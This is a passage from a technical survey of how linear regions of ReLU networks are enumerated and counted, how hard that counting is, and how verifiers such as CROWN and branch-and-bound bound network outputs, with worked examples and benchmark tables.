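IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) ∫ ∂F/∂x_i (x' + α(x - x')) dα,

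with α running from 0 to 1. Before 2019, people approximated the integral by averaging the gradient at sampled points. On each linear piece, though, the gradient is constant. One can therefore compute it once per piece, multiply it by the change in x_i across the piece, and add up the results to get the exact integral.

In the small example, take 0.5 as the baseline and 1.5 as the input. The gradient is -1 on the first piece and 0 on the second, so the exact value is 0.5 × (-1) + 0.5 × 0 = -0.5. This equals the total change in output, from -0.5 to -1, as it should. Sampling at 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 gives gradients of -1, -1, -1, 0 and 0. Their average is -0.6, an error of 20%.

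The calculation works only if the method keeps every cut at which a unit switches, even if the output's slope along the line stays the same there. The network's sensitivity to individual pixels may still change at such a cut, because the effects of these changes can cancel out along the line.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact values to measure the error of the sampling method on three convolutional networks that classify small photographs. They used every test image, a black baseline and the number of samples recommended by the inventors of integrated gradients. The average error was about 25% on the small network, 24% on the medium one and 45% on the large one. They then counted how many samples it took to stay within 5% of the exact value, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000:

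| Network | Samples, usual method | Samples, trapezoidal rule | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 137 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 150 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 269 | 223 | 14,065 |

The *trapezoidal rule* samples both ends of the line and gives each end half weight. It usually needed fewer samples, although every network had some images on which it did worse. According to Sotoudeh and colleagues, the official implementation of integrated gradients was changed to use this rule because of these results. For everyday use, a few hundred samples take less computation than an exact calculation with thousands of gradients. The exact value is most useful for finding out how many samples a particular network needs. It does not show whether integrated gradients explain the network's decision well.

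Sotoudeh and Thakur also used the pieces along a line to test a theory of *adversarial examples*, which are images that a network misclassifies after a change people barely notice. According to the theory, these exist because networks are too linear. This explanation relies on an image and its altered version lying on the same linear piece, but the lines between them crossed many pieces. That alone would not refute the theory, since neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. However, the gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, so a linear approximation was poor. In one set of normally trained networks, lines to adversarial images typically crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as lines in random directions, though about a quarter of the images showed no excess. In networks trained to resist such attacks,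 the same lines crossed as few as a fifth as many pieces, but it is unclear whether having fewer pieces makes a network more robust or the other way round.

### Why polygons are easier than higher-dimensional shapes

Sotoudeh and colleagues also describe a version of their method for any number of dimensions. It cuts a solid shape by cutting each flat side, and cuts each side by cutting its edges. They tried it and found that keeping track of all the sides, edges and corners took too much work. A polygon can be stored as just an ordered list of corners, because neighbouring corners in the list mark the edges. They know of no equally compact way to store higher-dimensional shapes. A five-dimensional box has 242 corners, edges and sides of various dimensions, and each cut can add more.

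Other methods avoid this problem by describing pieces with inequalities or activation patterns instead of listing their corners, so they work in any number of dimensions. However, they have to solve linear programs to find out which patterns occur. In the test by Sotoudeh and colleagues, a leading solver took more than 0.3 seconds to identify a single piece of an ACAS Xu network.

### Walking from piece to piece

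*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) starts from one input and records its activation pattern. Each unit contributes one inequality to the piece around that input, and the method discards the inequalities that the others imply. Each remaining inequality marks a side that the piece shares with a neighbour. The method works out each neighbour's pattern, adds new patterns to a queue, and repeats these steps for each queued pattern until none are left. Because every piece can be reached by moving between neighbours, the method finds them all.

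In the small example, suppose the walk starts at x = 0.7, where the first unit is on and the second is off. These states require x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 1. The first condition always holds inside [0.5, 1.5], so the starting piece is [0.5, 1] and its only neighbour is across x = 1. Switching the second unit on gives that neighbour, [1, 1.5], which has no other neighbours in the region.

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a neighbour as the result of flipping one entry in the pattern. It recommends the walk for finding pieces that inputs can reach in practice, since many theoretical patterns occur only far outside a system's operating range. A walk stopped early still gives an exact description of the area it has covered.

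Flipping one entry is not always enough to find a neighbouring piece, however. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and six ReLUs where two neighbouring pieces have the patterns 010110 and 001001. Five units switch at the same boundary because some units in the second layer depend on the same input as units in the first. A program that tried only single flips would find no neighbour across that boundary and could miss part of the region.

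### Cutting by hyperplanes and searching over patterns

*Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) builds on existing algorithms for *hyperplane arrangements*. A hyperplane is a flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three, and an arrangement is the set of cells that several hyperplanes cut out. Each unit in the first layer switches at one hyperplane, so the first layer's pieces are the cells of an arrangement. Within each cell, the units of the second layer also switch at hyperplanes, and the method cuts the cell again. Like SyReNN, the method works layer by layer, but it isn't restricted to planes. Balestriero and LeCun argue against estimating the pieces from random samples, because small pieces bias the result.

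Mixed-integer programming can also list the pieces, using the same kind of on/off variable z and large constant M as the encoding of property 8. If z is 1 when a unit is on and 0 when it is off, four inequalities relate the unit's sum s to its output v:

v ≥ 0
v ≥ s
v ≤ s + M(1 - z)
v ≤ Mz

If z = 1, the inequalities force v to equal s, and if z = 0, they force v to be 0. A solver looks for an input in the region and values of z that satisfy the inequalities for all units. One can then exclude that pattern of z values and search again until no others remain. In the small example, this finds two patterns. Any pattern with the first unit off would need x ≤ 0, which is outside the region. Stargalla and colleagues list two research groups that count pieces in a bounded region this way.

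Stargalla and colleagues found six different definitions of a linear region in the literature, so counts from different methods may not be comparable. Their six-unit example has seven activation patterns, but two occur only along a line, so five pieces have an area. Counting the pieces of the function the network computes, regardless of activation pattern, gives three or four, depending on the definition. The choice of definition makes little difference when checking a property, because dividing the pieces further adds work without changing the answer.

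### Networks with skip connections

A *skip connection* adds the output of an earlier layer to the input of a later one. Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, list the pieces of such networks by searching a tree of activation patterns. At each layer, the search chooses which units are on and adds the corresponding inequalities. If no input satisfies all the inequalities so far, the search can discard every longer pattern that starts the same way. Skip connections change only the formula for each unit's sum. On a given piece, the outputs of all earlier layers are affine functions of the input, so adding two of them gives another affine function and the inequalities remain linear.

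For each design, Joyce and Verschelde listed all the pieces of 100 small networks with two inputs and random weights, 50 with skip connections and 50 without. The networks with skip connections had more pieces every time. The largest networks had six layers of five units and averaged 207 pieces with skip connections and 118 without. Networks with three layers of six units averaged 138 with skip connections and 116 without. In a separate experiment, the gap persisted during training.

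They also tested whether a program could save work by storing the affine function for each piece that contains a training image. This test needed only the pieces that contained images, so they could use networks with hundreds of inputs. In a digit classifier with three layers of 32 units, about 3,200 of the 10,000 test images fell on a stored piece. With a skip connection, about 2,100 did. In a photograph classifier of the same size, only seven test images fell on a stored piece without the skip connection, and four with it. So even in a network with fewer than 100 hidden units, a new photograph almost always falls on a piece that contains no training image.

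### Which methods work in more than two dimensions

The walk between neighbours, the hyperplane method, mixed-integer programming and the pattern tree all accept regions with more than two dimensions. Full lists at the scale of an image classifier, however, come from the methods for lines and planes:

| Method | Dimensions | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a line | 1 | Over 60,000 units, often in seconds |
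| Cutting polygons | 2 | Up to 3,604 units, in seconds on a GPU |
| Sign patterns (Xiang and colleagues) | Any | 1,250 pieces in several minutes |
| Pattern tree (Joyce and Verschelde) | Any | 30 units and two inputs |

Joyce and Verschelde give full lists only for two-dimensional inputs, so their results don't show how well the pattern tree works in higher dimensions. Sotoudeh and colleagues expect methods for full-dimensional regions to improve, but expect methods specialised for lines and planes to remain much faster. An engineer checking a five-dimensional ACAS Xu property can therefore get exact answers quickly on chosen slices, but proving the property for the whole box requires a different method or far more computation.

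## What an exact description costs

The computation needed for an exact description depends mainly on how many linear pieces the region contains. In the worst case, even counting them is intractable. Networks with ordinary weights have far fewer pieces than the worst case, but the number still grows steeply with the dimension of the region.

### Six definitions of a piece

Of the six definitions that Stargalla and colleagues found in a survey of 22 papers, two depend on the activation patterns. The other four depend only on the function the network computes, so neighbouring pieces that share an affine formula can count as one.

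Their six-ReLU example, with inputs x and y, computes

max(-y, min(0, -x)).

| Definition | What counts as one piece | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, but only if the set has an area (or volume) | 5 |
| Convex region | One part of the coarsest division into convex, affine parts | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible connected area with one affine formula, without its border | 3 |
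| Closed connected region | The same, with its border | 3 |
| Affine region | All areas with the same affine formula, even if they are apart | 3 |

The function has only three formulas. It is 0 in the upper left quarter of the plane, -x in the wedge where y > x > 0, and -y everywhere else. The -y area covers 225 of the 360 degrees around the origin, so it isn't convex, and the third definition has to split it in two. The network's units split the same area into three, making five pieces in total. The last two activation patterns occur only on the two halves of the line y = 0.

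Open and closed pieces differ because a closed piece can extend along a line through another piece. On the right half of the line y = 0, the formulas 0 and -y agree, so the closed piece for 0 includes that half-line even though it lies inside the -y area. In other networks, such a line connects two areas that are otherwise separate. Stargalla and colleagues give a function with nine open pieces, eight closed pieces and seven affine pieces.

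These distinctions have caused mistakes. An algorithm published in 2022 for counting closed pieces merges the wrong sets to do that, but with a small correction it counts open pieces. During proofreading, ChatGPT spotted a false statement about open pieces in an earlier version of Stargalla and colleagues' own paper.

For most networks, the choice of definition matters less than the example suggests. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that, for almost all weights, most activation regions have different affine formulas. The counts are therefore usually close. They can differ greatly if a whole layer switches off, because many activation patterns then share one formula. Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair method uses one piece per activation pattern. For the small example network on [0.5, 1.5], all six definitions give two pieces.

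### How hard counting is in the worst case

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory a problem requires grows with the length of the input, which here is the list of the network's weights and biases. Five classes of problem matter for counting pieces:

- *P* contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the input length.
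- *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which a program can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time.
- *coNP* is the same with a proof of "no".
- *#P* contains the problems of counting how many valid proofs of "yes" there are.
- *FPSPACE* contains the problems, including counting problems, that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A problem is *hard* for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in the class. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists for NP-hard or #P-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

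It is easy to find out whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one piece. Under the definitions based on activation patterns, one checks only whether any unit responds to the input. Under the other four, one groups the units that switch at the same boundary and checks whether their bends cancel. In ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x), for example, both units switch at x = 0, but their bends cancel and the function is x.

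Counting the pieces exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues proved this by reducing from a known #P-hard problem, counting the cells into which a set of hyperplanes divides space. They built a network with one ReLU per hyperplane and showed that every cell gets its own affine formula, so counting the pieces would also count the cells. No one yet knows whether a fast algorithm can estimate the number for one hidden layer.

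With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide whether there is even a second piece, under the four definitions based on the function. The proof uses *SAT*, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Take the formula "(not x_1) and (x_1 or x_2)", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Only x_1 = 0, x_2 = 1 makes it true. The corresponding network computes

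f(x) = max(0, T(x) + 1/3 - P(x)).

P is a penalty equal to the number of false parts of the formula at each corner of the square, where each variable is 0 or 1. T is 0 at the corners and negative everywhere else. At (0, 1) both are 0, so the output is 1/3. At the other three corners P is 1 and the output is 0. Away from the corners, T is low enough to keep the output at 0. The network's graph is therefore flat except for a small bump around (0, 1).

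If no choice of values made the formula true, there would be no bump and only one piece. With n variables, a bump could be at any of 2^n corners. An algorithm that could always determine quickly whether there is a bump would also solve SAT quickly.

The same construction shows that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-complete when both have the same number of hidden layers, and at least two. An input on which their outputs differ proves that the functions are different, but such an input may be hard to find. If each network has only one hidden layer, a program can decide whether they compute the same function in polynomial time.

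Estimating the number of pieces is hard too. With three hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues could make each solution of the formula add at least 2^n pieces, where n is the number of inputs. The network then has one piece if the formula has no solution and at least 2^n + 1 if it has any, which is at least 65,537 for 16 inputs. Any estimate good enough to tell these two cases apart would again solve SAT. With two hidden layers, the proof rules out a somewhat narrower range of estimates, but those it leaves open must still allow an error almost exponential in n.

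Memory is less of a problem than time. To count activation regions, a program can go through every possible pattern, use linear programming to check whether any input produces it, and add 1 to a counter if so. It doesn't have to store the patterns it has checked, so counting regions under the first two definitions is in FPSPACE. Counting affine regions is also in FPSPACE, but the program has to go through possible affine formulas instead of patterns to avoid counting the same formula twice. An ACAS Xu network has about 10^90 possible patterns, so nobody could check them all. For convex regions, it is unclear whether any algorithm is guaranteed to finish, because there are infinitely many ways to divide up the input space.

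### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely, but it leaves open how slow the best algorithm must be. Stargalla and colleagues gave a more precise answer by assuming the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH). It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each part of the formula has three variables, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. If ETH is true, counting the pieces of a network with n inputs and two or more hidden layers takes exponential time in n under the four definitions based on the function.

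The hypothesis is false. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post from October, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in about

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than cn for every constant c. The result came with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean, for a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards.

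| Result on counting pieces | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Needs exponential time in the number of inputs | ETH | Support lost |
| Exact count impossible in polynomial time | #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm | Stands |
| Finding a second piece, or estimating the number, impossible in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Polynomial memory is enough for three definitions | None | Stands |

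Stargalla and colleagues also report that, with two or more hidden layers, counting is *W[1]-hard* in the number of inputs, n. This means that n probably has to appear in the exponent of m, the number of units, rather than only in a separate factor, as in 2^n × m³. The result does not assume ETH, but ETH was one reason to believe that W[1]-hard problems are difficult, so the case for that belief is now weaker.

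The hardness result may still be true even though it has lost its support, and the new algorithm does not give a faster way to count pieces. The hardness proof translates formulas into networks, but using the algorithm to count pieces faster would require translating networks into formulas without adding many variables. Fortnow points out that the known translations for two other problems, Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman, add too many variables for the algorithm to help.

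The refutation also has no practical effect on existing tools. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that its fastest version tries every possibility for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a longer formula. Fortnow predicted in a later post on Computational Complexity, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the search method that today's SAT solvers use.

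### How many pieces networks usually have

Deep networks can have exponentially many pieces. Take one input between 0 and 1 and a layer with two ReLUs that computes

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) - 4 ReLU(x - 0.5).

The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two pieces. Feeding the result into a second copy of the layer gives two peaks and four pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies use 20 ReLUs but produce 1,024 pieces.

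Such networks are rare, according to Hanin and Rolnick. To produce many pieces, a typical unit must switch on and off many times across the region. This requires either very steep slopes (every piece in the ten-layer example has a slope of 1,024 or -1,024) or slopes and biases that match closely. Random starting weights are unlikely to produce either, and both seem hard to learn by gradient descent.

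Hanin and Rolnick proved a limit on the average number of pieces in a large enough cube, for networks with random weights. With m ReLUs and n inputs, where m is at least n, the average number per unit of volume is at most

(Tm)^n / n!

The constant T depends on how steep the units' functions are and how tightly their biases cluster, and it could grow during training. The number of layers does not appear in the formula, although it can affect T. The result holds on average, so an individual network may have more pieces. It does not apply to convolutional networks, whose units share weights.

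For the whole input space, their experiments and an informal argument suggest about m^n / n! pieces. With one hidden layer and boundaries in general position, the exact number is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, n),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of m. For 300 ReLUs and two inputs, this gives 1 + 300 + 44,850 = 45,151, close to 300² / 2 = 45,000.

Hanin and Rolnick trained digit classifiers of several shapes to see whether training changes the number of pieces. They counted the pieces on planes through the origin and two random training images. Each network started with about m² / 2 pieces. The number fell slightly at first and then recovered, but it never grew exponentially. The final number was usually similar to the starting one even when they trained networks to memorise random data, where more pieces would have been useful.

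Other exact counts mostly fit this pattern. The exact ACAS Xu maps had roughly 31,000 to 39,000 pieces, below the 45,000 predicted for 300 ReLUs. In SyReNN's timings on six image classifiers, the number of pieces ranged from 7% to 93% of m² / 2. The counts should fall somewhat short, because the formula covers an infinite plane and each count covers only part of one. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to the largest number of pieces to expect, but it can be more than ten times too high.

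The formula also overestimates the number of pieces in the small random networks that Joyce and Verschelde studied, where they counted pieces across the whole plane. It gives 466 pieces for 30 ReLUs in one hidden layer, while their networks with 30 ReLUs in six layers of five, without skip connections, averaged 118. Both numbers are far below the 2^30 possible patterns, about a billion. Adding layers did not always increase the number of pieces. Networks with four layers of four units averaged 53.5 pieces, and those with five layers of four averaged 53.3.

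None of this contradicts the hardness results, which require only that some networks be difficult. Trained networks seem to have relatively few pieces, so Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster counting algorithms designed for such networks.

### Growth with dimension

The n in these formulas is the dimension of the region, so a line between two images has n = 1, however many pixels they have. For 300 ReLUs, the estimates are:

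| Dimension of the region | 300^n | 300^n / n! |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 90,000 | 45,000 |
| 3 | 27 million | 4.5 million |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 20 billion |
| 16 | about 4 × 10^39 | about 2 × 10^26 |

The middle column is the rougher estimate m^n. Dividing by n! makes it 120 times smaller in five dimensions, but it still grows steeply. These figures leave out the constant T, so they show the trend but are not predictions for a particular network.

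The formula does not apply when the region has more dimensions than the network has ReLUs. The limit on the average is then 2^m, the same as the worst case. This is true of a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 210 ReLUs if every pixel may vary.

Methods that check key points face a second difficulty, because each piece has several corners. In five dimensions, even the simplest possible piece has six. If an ACAS Xu box contained 20 billion pieces, the list of their corners would have at least 120 billion entries. At five numbers per corner and eight bytes per number, the list would take up nearly 5 terabytes.

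### Measured times on lines and planes

In their 2021 repair study, Sotoudeh and Thakur listed the pieces on 100 lines between clean and foggy digits in 1.0 second. The lines had 16,024 key points, or about 160 each. They listed the pieces on ten two-dimensional slices of an ACAS Xu property in 1.5 seconds.

No comparable measurement exists for a full five-dimensional ACAS Xu box, but earlier timings suggest how long listing its pieces could take. SyReNN lists about 300,000 pieces per second on a plane. If a method could match that speed in five dimensions, listing 20 billion pieces would take about 19 hours. A general-purpose solver, at more than 0.3 seconds per piece, would take at least 190 years on one machine.

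By comparison, Reluplex searched the whole five-dimensional box and found its counterexample to property 8 in about 11 hours. A verifier can save this much time because it doesn't have to list every piece. It can stop at the first counterexample, and it can rule out many pieces at once by showing that none of them contains one.

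## Bounding the outputs without listing the pieces

A verifier can rule out many linear pieces at once by computing output bounds that cover all of them. The amount of computation in the basic method depends on the size of the network, not on the number of pieces, but the bounds may be wider than the true range. If they are too wide to answer a question, the verifier splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part. The small example network, y = -ReLU(x) + ReLU(x - 1), illustrates each step over [0.5, 1.5], where its true range is [-1, -0.5].

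### Interval propagation

The simplest method gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a unit computes the sum s = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + ... + b, and each v_j lies between l_j and u_j. The smallest possible sum combines the lower limits of the numbers with positive weights and the upper limits of those with negative weights:

s ≥ b + (sum of w_j l_j where w_j > 0) + (sum of w_j u_j where w_j < 0)

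The largest possible sum uses the opposite limits. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero, and the method moves on to the next layer.

For the example, this gives the loose range found earlier, [-1.5, 0]. Wang, Pei and colleagues, who built the verifier Neurify, explain in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) that intervals ignore how different units depend on the same inputs.

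The error can grow from layer to layer. If y feeds into one more unit, ReLU(y + 0.8), the true output lies between 0 and 0.3, but intervals give 0 to 0.8.

One improvement is to keep a formula for each unit instead of two numbers. The first unit in the example is on throughout the region, so its output is exactly x. The second unit is *unstable*, meaning its sum can be positive or negative, so no single affine formula describes its output. If we replace that output with the range [0, 0.5], the result is still [-1.5, 0]. Keeping formulas helps more in larger networks, because most units are usually stable.

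### Linear relaxation

*Linear relaxation* encloses an unstable unit between two straight lines. If its sum s lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, then its output v = ReLU(s) satisfies

ks ≤ v ≤ u(s - l)/(u - l)

for any slope k from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line touches the graph at the bend, where s = 0, and never rises above it. A stable unit needs no relaxation, since its output is either s or 0 throughout.

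In the example, the second unit's sum is x - 1, which lies between -0.5 and 0.5. Its upper line is 0.5x - 0.25 and its lower line is k(x - 1). Since the first unit's output is x, we get

-x + k(x - 1) ≤ y ≤ -0.5x - 0.25.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals -0.5, the true maximum. The left-hand side is smallest at x = 1.5, where it equals -1.5 + 0.5k. The bounds are therefore [-1.5, -0.5] for k = 0 and [-1, -0.5], the exact range, for k = 1. Any k above 0.6 is enough to prove that y stays above -1.2, which intervals could not prove.

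Neurify makes the two lines parallel by setting k = u/(u - l). Here that gives k = 0.5 and a lower bound of -1.25.

### Passing bounds back through the layers

In a deeper network, the method starts at the output and works backwards. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, then replaces each of those with a line. For a lower bound on the network's output, it uses the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where the weight is negative. For an upper bound, it does the opposite. The result is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, so the method can repeat the step until only the network's inputs remain:

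f(x) ≥ a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 + ... + c

Over a box, the right-hand side is smallest when each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit.

The longer network's output is ReLU(y + 0.8). The sum y + 0.8 lies between -0.2 and 0.3, so the upper line is 0.6(y + 0.8 + 0.2), or 0.6y + 0.6. Replacing y with its own upper bound, -0.5x - 0.25, gives -0.3x + 0.45. The maximum of this bound is 0.3, at x = 0.5, which equals the network's true maximum.

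The method needs the limits l and u for every unstable unit before it can draw the lines. It finds them by treating each unit as the network's output and running the same backward pass from there, so the time grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Tighter limits bring the lines closer to the ReLU. The largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU is -lu/(u - l), which is 0.12 for the last unit. If we had used k = 0 earlier, that unit's limits would have been -0.7 and 0.3, and the gap would have been 0.21.

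*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a widely used framework of this kind. DeepPoly, which Sotoudeh and Thakur compared with exact pieces, also passes bounds backwards.

### Why verifiers optimise the slopes

Many methods choose the two lines that make the area between them as small as possible. In the example, the area is 0.25 for every k, so this rule cannot be used to choose k, even though the lower bound on y ranges from -1.5 to -1 depending on k.

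The best slope also depends on which quantity is being bounded. The earlier requirement was that y follow the line -0.25 - 0.5x. The error, which is the target line minus y, equals 0.5x - 0.25 - v, where v is the second unit's output. The upper bound on this error is 0.5 with k = 0 or k = 1, but with k = 0.5 it is 0.25, the true maximum. So k = 0.5 is best for bounding the error from above, while k = 1 is best for bounding y from below.

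A large network can have thousands of unstable units, each with its own slope. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the final bound, a method now called α-CROWN. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, so the program can stop at any time.

Most earlier complete verifiers, which could settle every question given enough time, used linear programming instead. They applied both lower lines, v ≥ 0 and v ≥ s, at once. Together with the upper line, these form a triangle around the ReLU. With the same limits l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as this linear program, but Xu and colleagues could get a tighter bound by choosing slopes that also tightened those limits. Their calculation also runs well on GPUs, and the complete verifier they built on it was about 30 times as fast as a basic one using linear programming.

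The triangle relaxation limits how tight the bounds from such methods can be. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gets past this limit by relaxing the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. This joint relaxation can need exponentially many inequalities, but a program can find in linear time one that a given point violates, so it adds only those it needs. Even the paper's fast version gave better results than the best possible bounds from triangles.

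### Other activation functions

Linear relaxation also works for smooth functions such as tanh, which have no linear pieces to list. The difficulty is finding lines that are certain to stay above or below the curve. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, present a general method called SLiR. It chooses a slope m and moves the line up until no part of the curve is above it. For an activation function f, the height of the line at s = 0 is

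b(m) = the maximum of f(s) - ms for s between l and u.

The line ms + b(m) is then a correct upper bound for any m, so gradient steps can adjust the slope freely. Taking the minimum instead gives the lower line. For the second ReLU in the example, m = 0.5 gives b = 0.25, and so the same upper line as before.

For tanh, a formula gives the few points where the maximum can occur. For functions without such a formula, SLiR first encloses the curve between piecewise linear functions. It does this once, before adjusting the slopes, so it avoids a computationally heavy check at every step.

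Kern and colleagues tested robustness on 100 images per network. On a digit classifier that uses the function x tanh(x), SLiR proved robustness for 86 images, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. This was by far the largest gain. With GELU, a common function in language models, SLiR proved robustness for 75 images and the best earlier method for 73. With a similar function called Swish, both proved it for 76. On a photograph classifier using x tanh(x), neither SLiR nor the earlier methods proved robustness for any image, although an attack had found no counterexample for 56 of the images.

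### Splitting inputs or units

Splitting the example at x = 1 leaves no unstable unit, so the method has no slope to choose and uses the exact formulas, -x on the left half and -1 on the right. Together, the two halves give exactly [-1, -0.5].

Intervals are still loose after this split because they bound -x and x - 1 separately on the right-hand half. Repeatedly halving that part raises the lower bound from -1.5 to -1.25 and then to -1.125, but it never reaches -1.

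| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | -1.5 | 0 |
| Intervals, split at x = 1 | -1.5 | -0.5 |
| Linear relaxation, k = 0 | -1.5 | -0.5 |
| Linear relaxation, k = 1 | -1 | -0.5 |
| Linear relaxation, split at x = 1 | -1 | -0.5 |
| True range | -1 | -0.5 |

*Branch and bound* repeats this process, splitting only the parts whose bounds are still too loose. One way to split is to halve the range of an input. This works well when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu. Halving the range of each of its five inputs once gives 32 boxes, whereas doing the same for all 784 pixels of a digit image gives 2^784.

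For images, verifiers usually split an unstable unit instead. One branch assumes that the unit's sum is at least zero and the other assumes that it is negative, so the unit is affine in each. Neurify first splits the units with the greatest influence on the output, as measured by the gradient. Later verifiers often choose a unit by estimating how much each split would tighten the bound. A more careful version of this method computes actual bounds for the few most promising units and picks the best.

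Splitting a unit restricts the inputs, and the bounds should take this into account. In the example, if the second unit is off, y = -x. A method that still lets x vary over all of [0.5, 1.5] gets a lower bound of -1.5, even though the unit is off only for x ≤ 1. Linear programs can include this condition directly, but plain bound propagation can't. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this problem by adding a multiple of the condition to the bound:

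y ≥ -x + β(x - 1), for any β ≥ 0.

This is correct because x - 1 is never positive on this branch. With β = 0 the bound is -1.5, and with β = 1 it is -1, the true minimum. The program adjusts β by gradient steps, as it does the slopes. Wang and colleagues report that this made branch and bound up to 1,000 times as fast as versions based on linear programming.

### When the search ends

The search has three possible outcomes:

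- The bounds on every remaining part satisfy the property, which proves it for the whole region.
- The verifier finds a counterexample, which disproves the property.
- Time or memory runs out, and the answer is "unknown".

Many verifiers first look for a counterexample by moving an input in the direction that brings the output closest to breaking the property. The relaxed problem can also provide a candidate, but the verifier then has to check it by running the real network on it. With k = 0, for example, the lower bound of -1.5 means that y might be below -1.2 at x = 1.5. The network's output there is -1, so x = 1.5 is not a counterexample.

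A *complete* verifier always reaches one of the first two outcomes if it has enough time. With ReLUs, it may have to split every unstable unit. Xu and colleagues point out that even this is not enough unless the verifier also detects branches that contain no inputs. Suppose the second and third units are both on in one branch of the longer network. The formula for the output is then y + 0.8 = -0.2, which seems to break the property "the output is never negative". But no input switches both units on, since y = -1 whenever the second one is on. A linear program can detect this, so the verifier can discard the branch.

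An *incomplete* verifier stops after computing bounds and may return "unknown" immediately. An "unknown" result does not show that the property is false. If branch and bound stops early, the lowest of the bounds on all remaining parts is still a correct bound for the whole region.

When a verifier leaves some cases undecided, the range of possible results can be wide. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained to resist small changes to its inputs. The verifier proved that 60.3% of the test images keep their correct label when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. For another 14.3%, it did not reach an answer within 1,000 seconds. The true share is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%.

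### Reusing work between searches

Engineers often run a series of similar checks on one network. For example, to find the largest safe box around an input, they try one size, then a larger or smaller one depending on the result. Most verifiers start from scratch each time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead saves *conflicts*, which are combinations of on and off units that the verifier has already ruled out.

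Suppose a verifier searches the example network for an x in [0.5, 1.5] with y > -0.4. It can rule out the case where the second unit is off, because y = -x is then at most -0.5. The same conflict holds for any region inside [0.5, 1.5], such as [0.6, 1.4], but not for [0.1, 1.5], where x = 0.1 gives y = -0.1. The verifier can therefore safely reuse the conflict only when the new input region and the new set of forbidden outputs both lie within the old ones.

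Conflicts can also determine a unit's state. If units 3 and 17 can't both be on, any branch with unit 3 on must have unit 17 off. A program for solving logical formulas makes these deductions during the search.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this to an existing verifier, Marabou, and tested it on three kinds of task. For two of them, they compared solving times:

| Task | Average time before | Average time after | Solved before | Solved after |
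|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe box around a digit | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 160 of 1,000 | 185 of 1,000 |
| Spacecraft docking, with input splitting | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 489 of 491 | 491 of 491 |

The speedup was larger for the docking questions, at 1.92 times compared with 1.35. When the verifier splits an input range, both new regions lie inside the old one, so all earlier conflicts remain valid. When it searches for the largest safe box, however, it can reuse conflicts only from larger boxes.

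The third task was to explain a traffic-sign classifier's answers by finding a small set of pixels that guarantees the answer, whatever the other pixels are. The measure was the size of the set found within a time limit. Over 70 images, the sets averaged 844 pixels with reuse and 849 without. The method could be added to any branch-and-bound verifier, but these results do not show how much it would help the fastest ones.

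### What current verifiers can solve

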